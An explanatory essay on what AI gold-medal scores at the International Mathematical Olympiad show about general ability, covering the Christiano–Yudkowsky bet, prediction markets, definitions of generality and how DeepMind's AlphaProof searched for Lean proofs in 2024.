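# Olympiad Gold Medals and Research Mathematics as Evidence of General Ability in AI

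## The olympiad, mathematical research and what is meant by generality

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs under a time limit. Research mathematics is slower and more open-ended, and involves finding and establishing things that nobody knew. AI systems reached a silver-medal score at the IMO in 2024 and a gold-medal score in 2025. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. People disagree about whether such results show general ability or only strength at a certain kind of task. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "mathematics", "research" and "general" in different senses.

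### The contest

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws teams from more than 110. Each team has up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, with pens, rulers and compasses but no books, calculators or computers. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory (the properties of whole numbers) and combinatorics (counting and arranging). *What is IMO?*, the organisers' summary, gives the planned order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so the problems are meant to get harder through each day.

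Each of the six solutions earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum score is 42. A correct answer without a proof is not enough for full marks, but an incomplete argument can earn some. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025), a Jury of the national team leaders approves the marking scheme. The contestant's own leader and two coordinators provided by the host organisation must then agree on a score for each solution, and the Jury decides the score if they cannot agree.

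The same rules require countries to propose new problems that no other competition has used, and everyone involved keeps the chosen six secret until the contest is over. This makes a new olympiad paper unusually good for testing AI, because its problems should not be in a system's training data. That data does include similar problems, though, since decades of past papers are public.

At most half of the contestants receive medals, unless two thirds of the Jury vote for more, and the ratio of gold to silver to bronze is roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold. The score needed for each medal depends on how hard the paper was and how the marks were distributed. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes how the Jury has since 2015 debated the boundaries using charts of medal counts with the scores hidden, so that leaders are less able to vote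 for boundaries that favour their own students. Gold required 24 points in 2021 and 35 in 2025, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, and all 42 in 1987. In 2026 it required 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), a score that would also have earned gold in 2024 but silver in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

So a medal reflects a student's rank among that year's contestants, not a fixed standard of mathematics. A student can also win gold while failing whole problems. One British student did so in 2026 with four complete solutions, one point on a fifth problem and none on the remaining one. AI systems are not official contestants, so a "gold-medal score" for an AI system means only that the same points would have earned a student gold.

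### Proofs in prose and proofs in code

A proof is an argument showing that a statement must hold in every case it covers. One example is the proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Any odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1 for some whole numbers *a* and *b*. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even whatever *a* and *b* are. Testing a billion pairs on a computer without finding an exception would not prove the claim.

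Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose mixed with symbols, for readers who can fill in the routine steps. How much to spell out is a matter of custom. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston recalls learning as a graduate student that every field has theorems and techniques that people may cite without proof because their colleagues already accept them. People who know the field judge whether such a natural-language proof is correct, and they can miss errors.

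A formal proof leaves no gaps for a reader to fill. Its author writes both the statement and the argument in a computer language, and a program checks every step against a small set of logical rules. The language in widest use for the work discussed here is Lean. In Lean, a proof that *a* ≤ *c* follows from *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c* looks like this:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c :=
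  Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂
```

The first line is the statement: three whole numbers, two assumptions labelled h₁ and h₂, and the conclusion. The second line is the proof, which applies a known fact about ≤ to the two assumptions. For longer proofs, people write *tactics*, commands that build the proof piece by piece. After each line Lean either accepts the step or signals an error, and it displays "No goals" when nothing remains to prove, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) explains. Lean then turns the tactics into one complete derivation, which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), the kernel never receives the tactics. The check is therefore the same whether a person or a machine wrote them.

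The kernel provides a very strong but narrow guarantee that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written. As *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out, it does not establish that the formal statement matches the informal claim, that the theorem assumes no more than its source does, or that the result was worth proving. If someone has defined multiplication wrongly, a flawless proof about "multiplication" is about something else. People still have to read the statement and the definitions, but they can leave checking the proof to the machine.

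### What a research mathematician does

A typical research project starts without a statement to prove. A mathematician notices a pattern in some examples, guesses a general statement (a conjecture) and tries it on small cases. Often a counterexample turns up, and the mathematician has to change the statement or the definitions. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the process as a loop of discovery, proof and refutation. Once a conjecture has survived for a while, the mathematician breaks it into smaller claims (lemmas) and tries to prove those, usually after several approaches have failed.

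In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), a group of eleven mathematicians, set AI systems a test drawn from their own unpublished work. They argue that most of the important parts of modern research lie in working out what the question is and building a framework in which it can be answered. Popular accounts tend to leave these parts out and show only the search for a solution to an old, well-specified problem. The paper's example is the Poincaré conjecture, which characterises the three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a kind of dynamics that explains how such objects change.

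Research also continues after the proof. Liu divides it into six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes how other mathematicians then slowly digest a result, connect it to related ones and finally put it into textbooks, with the right proof and not merely the first one. Tao considers this last step the most valuable. This reflects Thurston's view that mathematicians have no quota of theorems to produce, and that they succeed when people come to understand mathematics better. Not every mathematician need accept this view, but "doing research" plainly covers several abilities, including proving a statement that someone else has already formulated.

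### Definitions of generality

General ability has no agreed definition. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence that makes breadth the criterion. Chollet (2019) quotes it in *On the Measure of Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

A toy formula shows how little one result can establish about breadth. Suppose each task *i* has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, with the weights adding up to 1, and a system's score on it, *s<sub>i</sub>*, lies between 0 and 1. Generality is then the weighted average

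*G* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *s<sub>i</sub>*.

If olympiad problems carry one per cent of the weight, a perfect score on them is compatible with any value of *G* from 0.01 to 1. Narrowing that range requires either scores on other tasks or a reason to think that scores on different tasks correlate. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people's results on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests correlate, and he proposed a single factor of general intelligence to explain this. A person's strong result on one test is therefore evidence of how they would do on others. Whether machines' scores correlate in the same way is an empirical question.

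Chollet thinks that breadth of skill is still the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce skill at almost any given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency across a range of tasks, allowing for what the system had built in, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from what it had met before. If two systems both score 35 at the IMO, one after practising on a thousand problems and the other after ten million, this definition rates them very differently despite their equal scores. The problem hardly arises with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, but a machine may have acquired the skill in another way.

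Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. *Local* generalization is the ability to handle new instances of a familiar kind of task. *Broad* generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the developers did not foresee. *Extreme* generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization across the range of tasks that people deal with. An unseen IMO problem is new, but it belongs to a genre with more than sixty years of examples. Solving it is probably closer to local generalization, though solving one that needs an unfamiliar idea would be evidence of something broader.

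Both approaches have critics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. It also warns that Chollet's definition can be so narrow that its benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles, measures only aptitude for such puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. A workable definition, drawing on both approaches, is that a general system does well on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, including ones unlike those it trained on.

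### Three claims and the arguments that connect them

Discussions of AI and mathematics often conflate the claims that a system can win contests, that it can do research and that it is generally capable. Marking a system's answers settles the first claim. The second is vaguer, because a system might prove other people's conjectures for years without posing a good one itself. The third extends to abilities outside mathematics. None of the three logically implies another. Most people are generally capable but couldn't win an olympiad medal or prove a new theorem, and a machine might conceivably do both and be of little use for anything else.

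Sceptics about contests argue roughly as follows:

1. Contest problems come from a few areas, need little advanced theory and yield to known tools within hours.
2. Research needs specialised theory, sustained work over weeks or years, and judgement about what to ask.
3. In a machine, skill at one class of task is no evidence of skill at another unless something shows that the two go together.
4. So contest success shows neither research ability nor generality, and research is the real test.

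Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026), in *RIEMANN-BENCH*, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, stress that the IMO is narrow, since it excludes even calculus and its problems often depend on a single insight. Abouzaid and colleagues call contest questions "an artificial domain". The premise about machines is in effect Chollet's.

That premise supports the negative part of the conclusion well enough, but not the idea that research is the real test, because it applies to research too. On Chollet's account, no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range. A sceptic who wants research to be decisive therefore has to add that research is such a task. Liu gives some support for this by observing that the frontier is by definition absent from the training data, so a system has to learn while it works. But Liu also finds it unclear whether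 ability in one area of mathematics carries over to another, for people or for models, which is a reason not to treat research as one broad skill.

The opposing argument appears in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), an interview with Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's olympiad model. In premise form it comes to this:

1. The methods behind the contest result were general-purpose and not built for mathematics.
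2. Olympiad proofs demand long, coherent work that no simple answer key can grade, and many useful tasks outside mathematics are like that.
3. Methods that succeed on such tasks in one field will succeed on them in others.
4. So contest success is an early sign of reasoning that will spread.

Wei illustrates the growing length of tasks with school exercises that take a good mathematician a second or two, problems from an American contest that take about ten minutes each, and IMO problems that take ninety minutes each. The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which Wei puts forward as a hope. The case for mathematics as a training ground also contains a tension. Hsu stresses that proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, while Wei chose mathematics partly because people can agree on whether a proof is right, which they often cannot do with a poem. Proofs therefore take a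 system only part of the way towards loosely specified work. The conclusion is a prediction about methods and the systems that later come out of them, so one model that wins gold and does badly elsewhere would not refute it.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

Forecasts made before a result show, without hindsight, what people expected and what they thought the result would mean. Contest scores are mainly evidence about contest performance, though the pattern of solved and missed problems can show whether a system's success depends on the type of problem. The later careers of human medallists can show whether olympiad success and research success go together in people, but applying any such link to machines requires assuming that they acquire their skill much as people do.

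Research problems test claims about mathematical research more directly than olympiad problems do. Abouzaid and colleagues used questions that they had answered but not published, because today's systems search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they solved a published problem or found its solution. Such a test could show that a system proves research-level statements without help, but not that it would have chosen those statements itself. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof Second Batch* that they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to test whether a system can produce interesting conjectures and useful definitions.

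A system that solves an open problem had no known answer to find, and its solution shows what it can do at its best. Such solutions are poor evidence of how often it succeeds. Tao complains that developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. Only transfer studies, which train a system on mathematics and then measure it on other work, test the claim of generality directly, and even they cover only the tasks their designers thought to include.

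## The bet on an olympiad gold and other forecasts made in advance

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on AI risk, recorded their estimates of the chance that an AI system would win gold at an IMO by 2025. Christiano said less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about how steadily AI would improve. Christiano expects fairly steady progress wherever many people work on a problem that is worth a lot of money, while Yudkowsky expects more sudden jumps, some of them from neglected areas of the field. In a long exchange that autumn, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) went through game-playing programs, machine translation and self-driving cars, looking for a prediction they clearly disagreed on. Theorem proving came up in the discussion afterwards, when Yudkowsky guessed that he was the more optimistic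 of the two about it.

The two men took the event for their bet from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI system that wins gold. The system receives each problem in a formal language and has to return a formal proof. Partial solutions earn nothing, and the developers must publish the system before the first day of the contest. Neither man cared about publication, so they dropped that requirement from their bet.

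Christiano at first thought the challenge was well over five years away, and he gave it less than a 4% chance of being met by the end of 2025. A reader pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave it about 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it twice that. Christiano then went through the IMO papers from 2011 to 2020 to judge which of them a very impressive theorem prover might manage. Four looked unlikely, four tough but possible, and two possible. Four complete solutions had been enough for gold more often than he remembered, and he raised his figure to 8%. He later commented on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the bet, that he had seen no new AI results that week and had overestimated how hard the problems were, so the revision wasn't really about AI forecasting.

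### What Christiano would conclude from each result

Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. A system had to exist before the contest, work under its time limits and reach a gold-medal score in any year from 2022 to 2025. He separately put a 4% chance on a system solving the "hardest problem" on one of those exams, and Yudkowsky gave no probability for that.

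In the post, Christiano also describes how a gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of "transformative" AI by 2040, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly capable very abruptly, would rise from 30% to 50%. A bronze or silver, which he gave a probability of maybe 20%, would change neither. A gold won without solving the hardest problems would raise both, but by less.

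Christiano thought the result would have little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. Much of his argument with Yudkowsky had been about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, and he didn't think the result would test that either, because few people had been working on theorem proving.

### Scoring the two forecasts

One can score two forecasters by dividing the probabilities they gave to whatever then happened. Taking the figures as exactly 8% and 16%:

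- Gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1, so Yudkowsky gains one bit.
- No gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095, and log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13, so Christiano gains about an eighth of a bit.

Someone who had trusted the two equally would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 after a gold, but Christiano by only 52% to 48% without one. This is fair to Christiano because, on either man's figures, he was much more likely to collect his small gain. By his own probabilities, he could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits. By Yudkowsky's probabilities, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits. So neither could expect the bet to settle much, and Christiano wished they had a bigger portfolio of bets.

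Even the factor of 2 is too large to apply to everything else the two men believe. Christiano's post originally suggested giving Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of his own after a gold. A reader objected that something like 1.05 was more sensible, and Christiano basically agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. The calculation compares two people who had each thought about the IMO for a few hours, which is a poor test of their wider views of AI. It also ignores timing, although a gold in 2022 would have been much worse for Christiano than one in 2025. Yudkowsky also thought a gold was unlikely. After a gold, someone who had said 50% would have beaten him by log₂ (0.50 / 0.16) ≈ 1.6 bits, more than the margin by which he could beat Christiano.

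### Problems that are hard for people and easy for machines

Readers of the 2022 post saw another difficulty, which is that the IMO's jury chooses problems that are hard for students and has no particular reason to consider whether they are hard for computers.

For example, some inequalities can be proved by writing an expression as a sum of squares, which is never negative. The inequality *a*² + *b*² ≥ 2*ab* holds because *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* = (*a* − *b*)². A program can search for such sums of squares in far messier expressions. One commenter thought that problem 3 of the 2005 IMO would have a one-line formal proof of this kind if someone had written the right tactic and the squares were small enough to find in time.

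Geometry is similar. Once a program has given every point coordinates, "*AB* is perpendicular to *CD*" becomes the equation

(*x<sub>B</sub>* − *x<sub>A</sub>*)(*x<sub>D</sub>* − *x<sub>C</sub>*) + (*y<sub>B</sub>* − *y<sub>A</sub>*)(*y<sub>D</sub>* − *y<sub>C</sub>*) = 0.

The other conditions become equations too, so the problem turns into algebra. Solving it by hand might take a good contestant many hours, but it suits an equation solver well.

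A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO, applied this to the 2015 IMO paper. Problems 3 and 4 were geometry that a solver could solve by long, routine work. Problem 1 was easy combinatorics, problem 2 was an equation in whole numbers, and problem 5 was a functional equation, which asks for all functions with a given property. A dedicated program might have scored 35 without coming close to solving problem 6, which was combinatorics.

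Christiano accepted much of this. He said that solving the hardest problems correlates closely with winning gold among people, but he expected the correlation to be noisy for machines. He mainly doubted that a machine could solve hard combinatorics problems that need an idea devised for that particular problem. So, years before any AI gold, both he and his critics thought that a machine could win one on a favorable set of problems without the ability that a gold indicates in a student. The terms of the bet allowed this, since a collection of special-purpose solvers would have counted as much as a general system.

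### The "hardest problem" in 2024 and 2025

Christiano would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but he committed to a rule instead. Under that rule, problem 6 counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 counts as the hardest.

| IMO | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Hardest under the rule | Did an announced AI entry solve it? |
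|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | No |

The exception mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's silver-medal system solved problem 6, a functional equation that nearly all the students failed to solve, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Without the exception, Christiano's 4% event would have appeared to have happened. He had written the rule more than two years earlier because he expected some types of problems to be easier for machines, and the system's misses fitted that expectation. The solution to problem 6 would probably have failed the time condition anyway. The programmer Simon Willison quotes DeepMind's statement that its systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others.

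In 2025 neither exception applied. Problem 6 remained the hardest, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind solved it.

### How the bet came out

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on Manifold when he would concede. He required a credible public announcement that a system built before 15 July 2025 had completely solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The proofs could be formal or in ordinary prose. The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems, and it could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself. A company could mark its own solutions if the marks looked defensible. It could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. He would give the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made within a week of the contest, unless there were clear signs of such adjustment.

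OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, three days after the second exam, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Both reported five complete solutions worth 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, so the ban on partial credit made no difference. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), describes two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. Three former medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score. IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions, and Google also reported that it kept to the time limit.

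The published details therefore met Christiano's main conditions, but outsiders could not check how the companies had chosen the submitted proofs, or whether they had changed anything after seeing the problems. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Mowshowitz quotes Tao, who declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. Tao pointed out that a team would find the contest far easier if its leader could collect several solutions to each problem and submit only the best. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing the systems with students, but Christiano had already said how he would treat such doubts.

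A later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that the market resolved to "yes" and that Christiano confirmed this. Mowshowitz considers the outcome less than clear-cut because problem 6 remained unsolved. Christiano lost on the gold, but his separate forecast about the hardest problem held. Yudkowsky earns his one bit, and Christiano owes the smaller of the revisions he had promised to make to his beliefs.

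### Prediction markets and other wagers

The Manifold market gives a rough record of how opinion moved. Its price is the probability of "yes" implied by the traders' bets.

| Time | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Early 2022, soon after opening | 58%, then 40% after one trader's bet |
| July 2024, after the silver-medal score | 69% |
| Peak reported before the 2025 contest | about 85% |
| July 2025, just before OpenAI's announcement | about 40% |
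| Just after it | 93% |

The drop before the contest is odd, but traders had reasons for doubt, including the silver-medal system's weakness at combinatorics and its long running times. On a second market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one trader cited a test in which leading language models scored below 5% on the US olympiad.

The wording of a market also affects its price. The same discussion mentions real-money markets at 30% when Manifold stood at 70%, and another trader suspected that the real-money markets required an open-source system. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists a real-money market with about $1 million in trades. It would pay out only if the Grand Challenge or a related prize recognised a winner, and in the latest trades listed, "yes" sold for a tenth of a cent on the dollar. The gold-medal systems of 2025 wrote their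 proofs in prose and were not public before the contest, so they did not meet the Grand Challenge's original rules.

In early 2023 a contributor to the forum LessWrong bet Michael Vassar $500, at even odds, that an AI would win an olympiad gold by 2026. The bettor argued that once machines beat people at mathematics, there would be no fundamental ability at which people were still better. Several readers disagreed. One expected AI systems that would be very good at mathematics but incompetent at most real-world tasks, much as DeepMind's Go-playing program is incompetent at everything except Go. The 2025 scores appear to have won the bettor the $500, but they don't settle whether an AI that excels at mathematics will also be good at other things.

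Most forecasters expected an AI gold later than it came. Mowshowitz reproduces the Metaculus community's median date, which was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. In 2021 Alex Wei, who later joined OpenAI, predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of much easier contest problems, by July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic. Even after joining OpenAI, he considered a gold in 2025 "really unlikely", as he recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

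The most useful forecast for judging generality was probably a conditional one. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* distinguished results that might generate hype from those that would be informative. Its author, Greg Burnham, gave AlphaProof, DeepMind's formal system, a 70% chance of winning gold. Almost all of that probability came from the case where the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem, and he thought a gold in that case would reveal little about new abilities. The exam did have at most one. Problem 3 was also unusually easy. Over 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. However, Burnham had not expected language models to write such proofs so soon, and he counted that as clear progress. In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), he concluded that the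 five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

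## How AlphaProof reached the silver-medal score in 2024

On 25 July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems. Gold required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved one. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives this breakdown:

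| Problem | Subject | System that solved it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | None | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | None | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |

### Learning from eighty million statements

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and gradually favouring the moves that won. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof applies a similar method to proofs. A move is a Lean tactic, and the system wins if Lean accepts the finished proof.

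Unlike a chess program, which can create its own practice games, AlphaProof needed a supply of statements to prove, and people have written relatively few in Lean. So the team trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about a million problems into 80 million formal statements, the figure given in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Some translations changed the meaning, but *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a detailed analysis of the result, points out that this does little harm in training because a mistranslated problem is still a problem to practise on. The new statement may well be false, but AlphaProof could learn from that too, because it spent half its training attempts trying to disprove statements.

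AlphaProof's central component is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. It receives the current state of a proof (the assumptions and what remains to be proved), suggests next tactics and estimates how promising the state is. The team first trained it on 300,000 examples of a proof state and the tactic that followed, taken from Mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean proofs. They then used reinforcement learning, which made successful tactics more likely whenever Lean accepted a proof or a disproof. According to the settings Hubert and colleagues published, the store of examples from the system's own attempts held 60 million, 200 times the number from Mathlib.

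The settings also determine how much effort each statement gets. The first attempt at a statement has a budget of 250 search steps, and the budget grows by 17% after each failure until it reaches a cap of 16,000 after 27 failures. Statements that the system has fully proved get a thousandth of the weight of those it classes as interesting, so practice concentrates on the interesting ones.

### A search in Lean

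One of AlphaProof's shortest published proofs is of problem 2 from the 2020 IMO. With the assumptions relabelled and the factors of the product reordered, the Lean statement is:

```
theorem imo_2020_p2 (a b c d : ℝ)
    (h₁ : a ≥ b) (h₂ : b ≥ c) (h₃ : c ≥ d) (h₄ : d > 0)
    (h₅ : a + b + c + d = 1) :
    a^a * b^b * c^c * d^d * (a + 2*b + 3*c + 4*d) < 1
```

The difficulty is that the variables appear as exponents. AlphaProof's proof has two tactics, and the first removes the exponents with a theorem from Mathlib. For non-negative numbers *x<sub>i</sub>* and weights *w<sub>i</sub>* that add up to 1, the theorem states that the product of the powers *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*w<sub>i</sub>*</sup> is at most the sum of the terms *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*. AlphaProof used *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as both the numbers and the weights, which gives

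*a<sup>a</sup>b<sup>b</sup>c<sup>c</sup>d<sup>d</sup>* ≤ *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*².

It is now enough to show that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*)(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²) < 1, which contains only ordinary powers. The second tactic, `nlinarith`, multiplies known inequalities together and searches for a combination that proves the goal. AlphaProof gave it hints, including the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c* and *c* − *d*. Readers of Christiano's bet had expected machines to prove some olympiad inequalities in much this way.

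The published proof shows only the branch that worked. To find it, the network proposes a handful of tactics for the opening state, and Lean runs them. Lean rejects some with an error, and each of the others produces a new state from which the search can continue. AlphaZero's rule for choosing where to look next, in simplified form, is to take the tactic with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

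Here *Q* is the average value of what the search has found after that tactic, *P* is the probability the network gave the tactic beforehand, *N* is the number of times the search has visited the state, *n* is the number of times it has tried the tactic there, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a state 16 times. A tactic with *Q* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.6 that it has tried 15 times scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.65. A tactic with *Q* = 0.3 and *P* = 0.4 that it has tried once scores 0.3 + 0.4 × 4/2 = 1.1. The search tries the second tactic next, even though its average value so far is lower.

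Unlike a chess move, a single proof tactic can leave several goals, all of which must be proved. Induction, for example, leaves the case of 0 and the step from *n* to *n* + 1. *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, explains that the search values such a tactic by its hardest remaining goal. Otherwise, an easy first case could make a hopeless approach look good.

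Training rewarded correctness but not elegance, which shows in the proofs' odd structure and syntax. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a forum thread that Wieser (2024) opened for Lean users, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof of problem 2 begins with induction on the number 12. All the substantive reasoning is in the base case. Kim Morrison, another Lean user, thought the bizarre syntax showed that the system had learned mostly by playing against Lean rather than by reading human proofs.

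### Practising on variants of one problem

The team used *test-time reinforcement learning* for the hardest problems, where ordinary search was not enough. AlphaProof generates variants of the problem and tries to prove or disprove them. For the inequality above, variants might have three variables instead of four, or a 3 in place of the 4. Each success adjusts the network for that problem only, and AlphaProof then tries the original again, repeating the process until it finds a proof or the team stops it. *AlphaProof and the IMO* compares this to what people do when they are stuck, although AlphaProof works through millions of variants where a person would try a few.

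Hubert and colleagues report success rates on past IMO problems stated in Lean. A TPU-day is one day of computing on a TPU, one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| With test-time learning, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
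| With test-time learning, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first. Results improved by 28 percentage points in algebra and 37 in number theory, but only 9 in combinatorics, so the two combinatorics problems AlphaProof missed in 2024 were not just bad luck. The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the variants, because the runs with test-time learning also used at least a hundred times as much computation as the longest search without it.

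### Geometry and guessed answers

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that uses geometric rules to work out what follows from a diagram. If that doesn't settle the problem, the language model suggests something to add to the diagram, and the program starts again. Problem 4 was to prove that two angles add up to 180°. The system added a point that formed a right angle with two existing points, which created the pairs of similar triangles needed for the proof. It finished 19 seconds after receiving the problem in its formal language. Before the contest, it could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years, up from 53% for its predecessor.

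The other solved problems each asked for an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof received them with the answer left blank. A reader in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread started by Wieser (2025), quotes the Nature paper's explanation of how the team filled the blank. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a publicly available language model that could also run Python code, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. The candidates included the right answer to every problem that needed one. AlphaProof therefore had the right number for problem 5 but could not find the proof, which settles a doubt raised in *AlphaProof and the IMO* about whether it missed the problem because nobody gave it that number.

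### How the conditions differed from a contestant's

Members of the team translated the problems into formal language by hand. For problem 6 this was fairly routine. The original, in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024), concerns functions *f* on the rational numbers for which, whatever *x* and *y* are, at least one of two equations holds:

*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y* or *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*).

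These can be translated into Lean almost symbol for symbol. Problem 5 was much harder to translate. It asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters. A student can understand the question in one reading, but the team reportedly took more than a day to express it because Lean had no convenient notion of a strategy.

I would not take points off the three solutions, because a faithful translation reveals little about the proof and the mathematics is AlphaProof's own. But no contestant gets this help, and AlphaProof could not have started on any of the problems without it.

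Time is a more serious difference. Contestants have nine hours in all, while Google DeepMind (2025) later said the 2024 computation took two to three days. In the 2024 thread, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days. *AlphaProof and the IMO* discounts the delay because better engineering can presumably shorten it. That is reasonable for judging what AlphaProof can prove at all, but not for comparing it with a medallist, because medals rank students who all had the same time limit. The limit matters particularly for Problem 6, which is hard partly because a solution needs a long chain of intermediate results. DeepMind reports finding only one solution within minutes, for the geometry problem, so the systems might have scored only 7 points under the contestants' time limit.

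Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, recalled in a talk that AlphaProof had seemed close to an intermediate result worth one point on problem 3. The team let it run for another day, but it made no further progress. The point would have raised the score to 29, enough for a gold medal.

The marking is less of a concern. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, scored the solutions under the IMO's rules, and Lean had already checked every step of AlphaProof's three solutions. AlphaProof could make any number of attempts, and Lean identified the correct one, so no person had to. This was itself an advantage over students in the exam hall, who cannot be certain that a proof is right.

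### A general method and a specialised system

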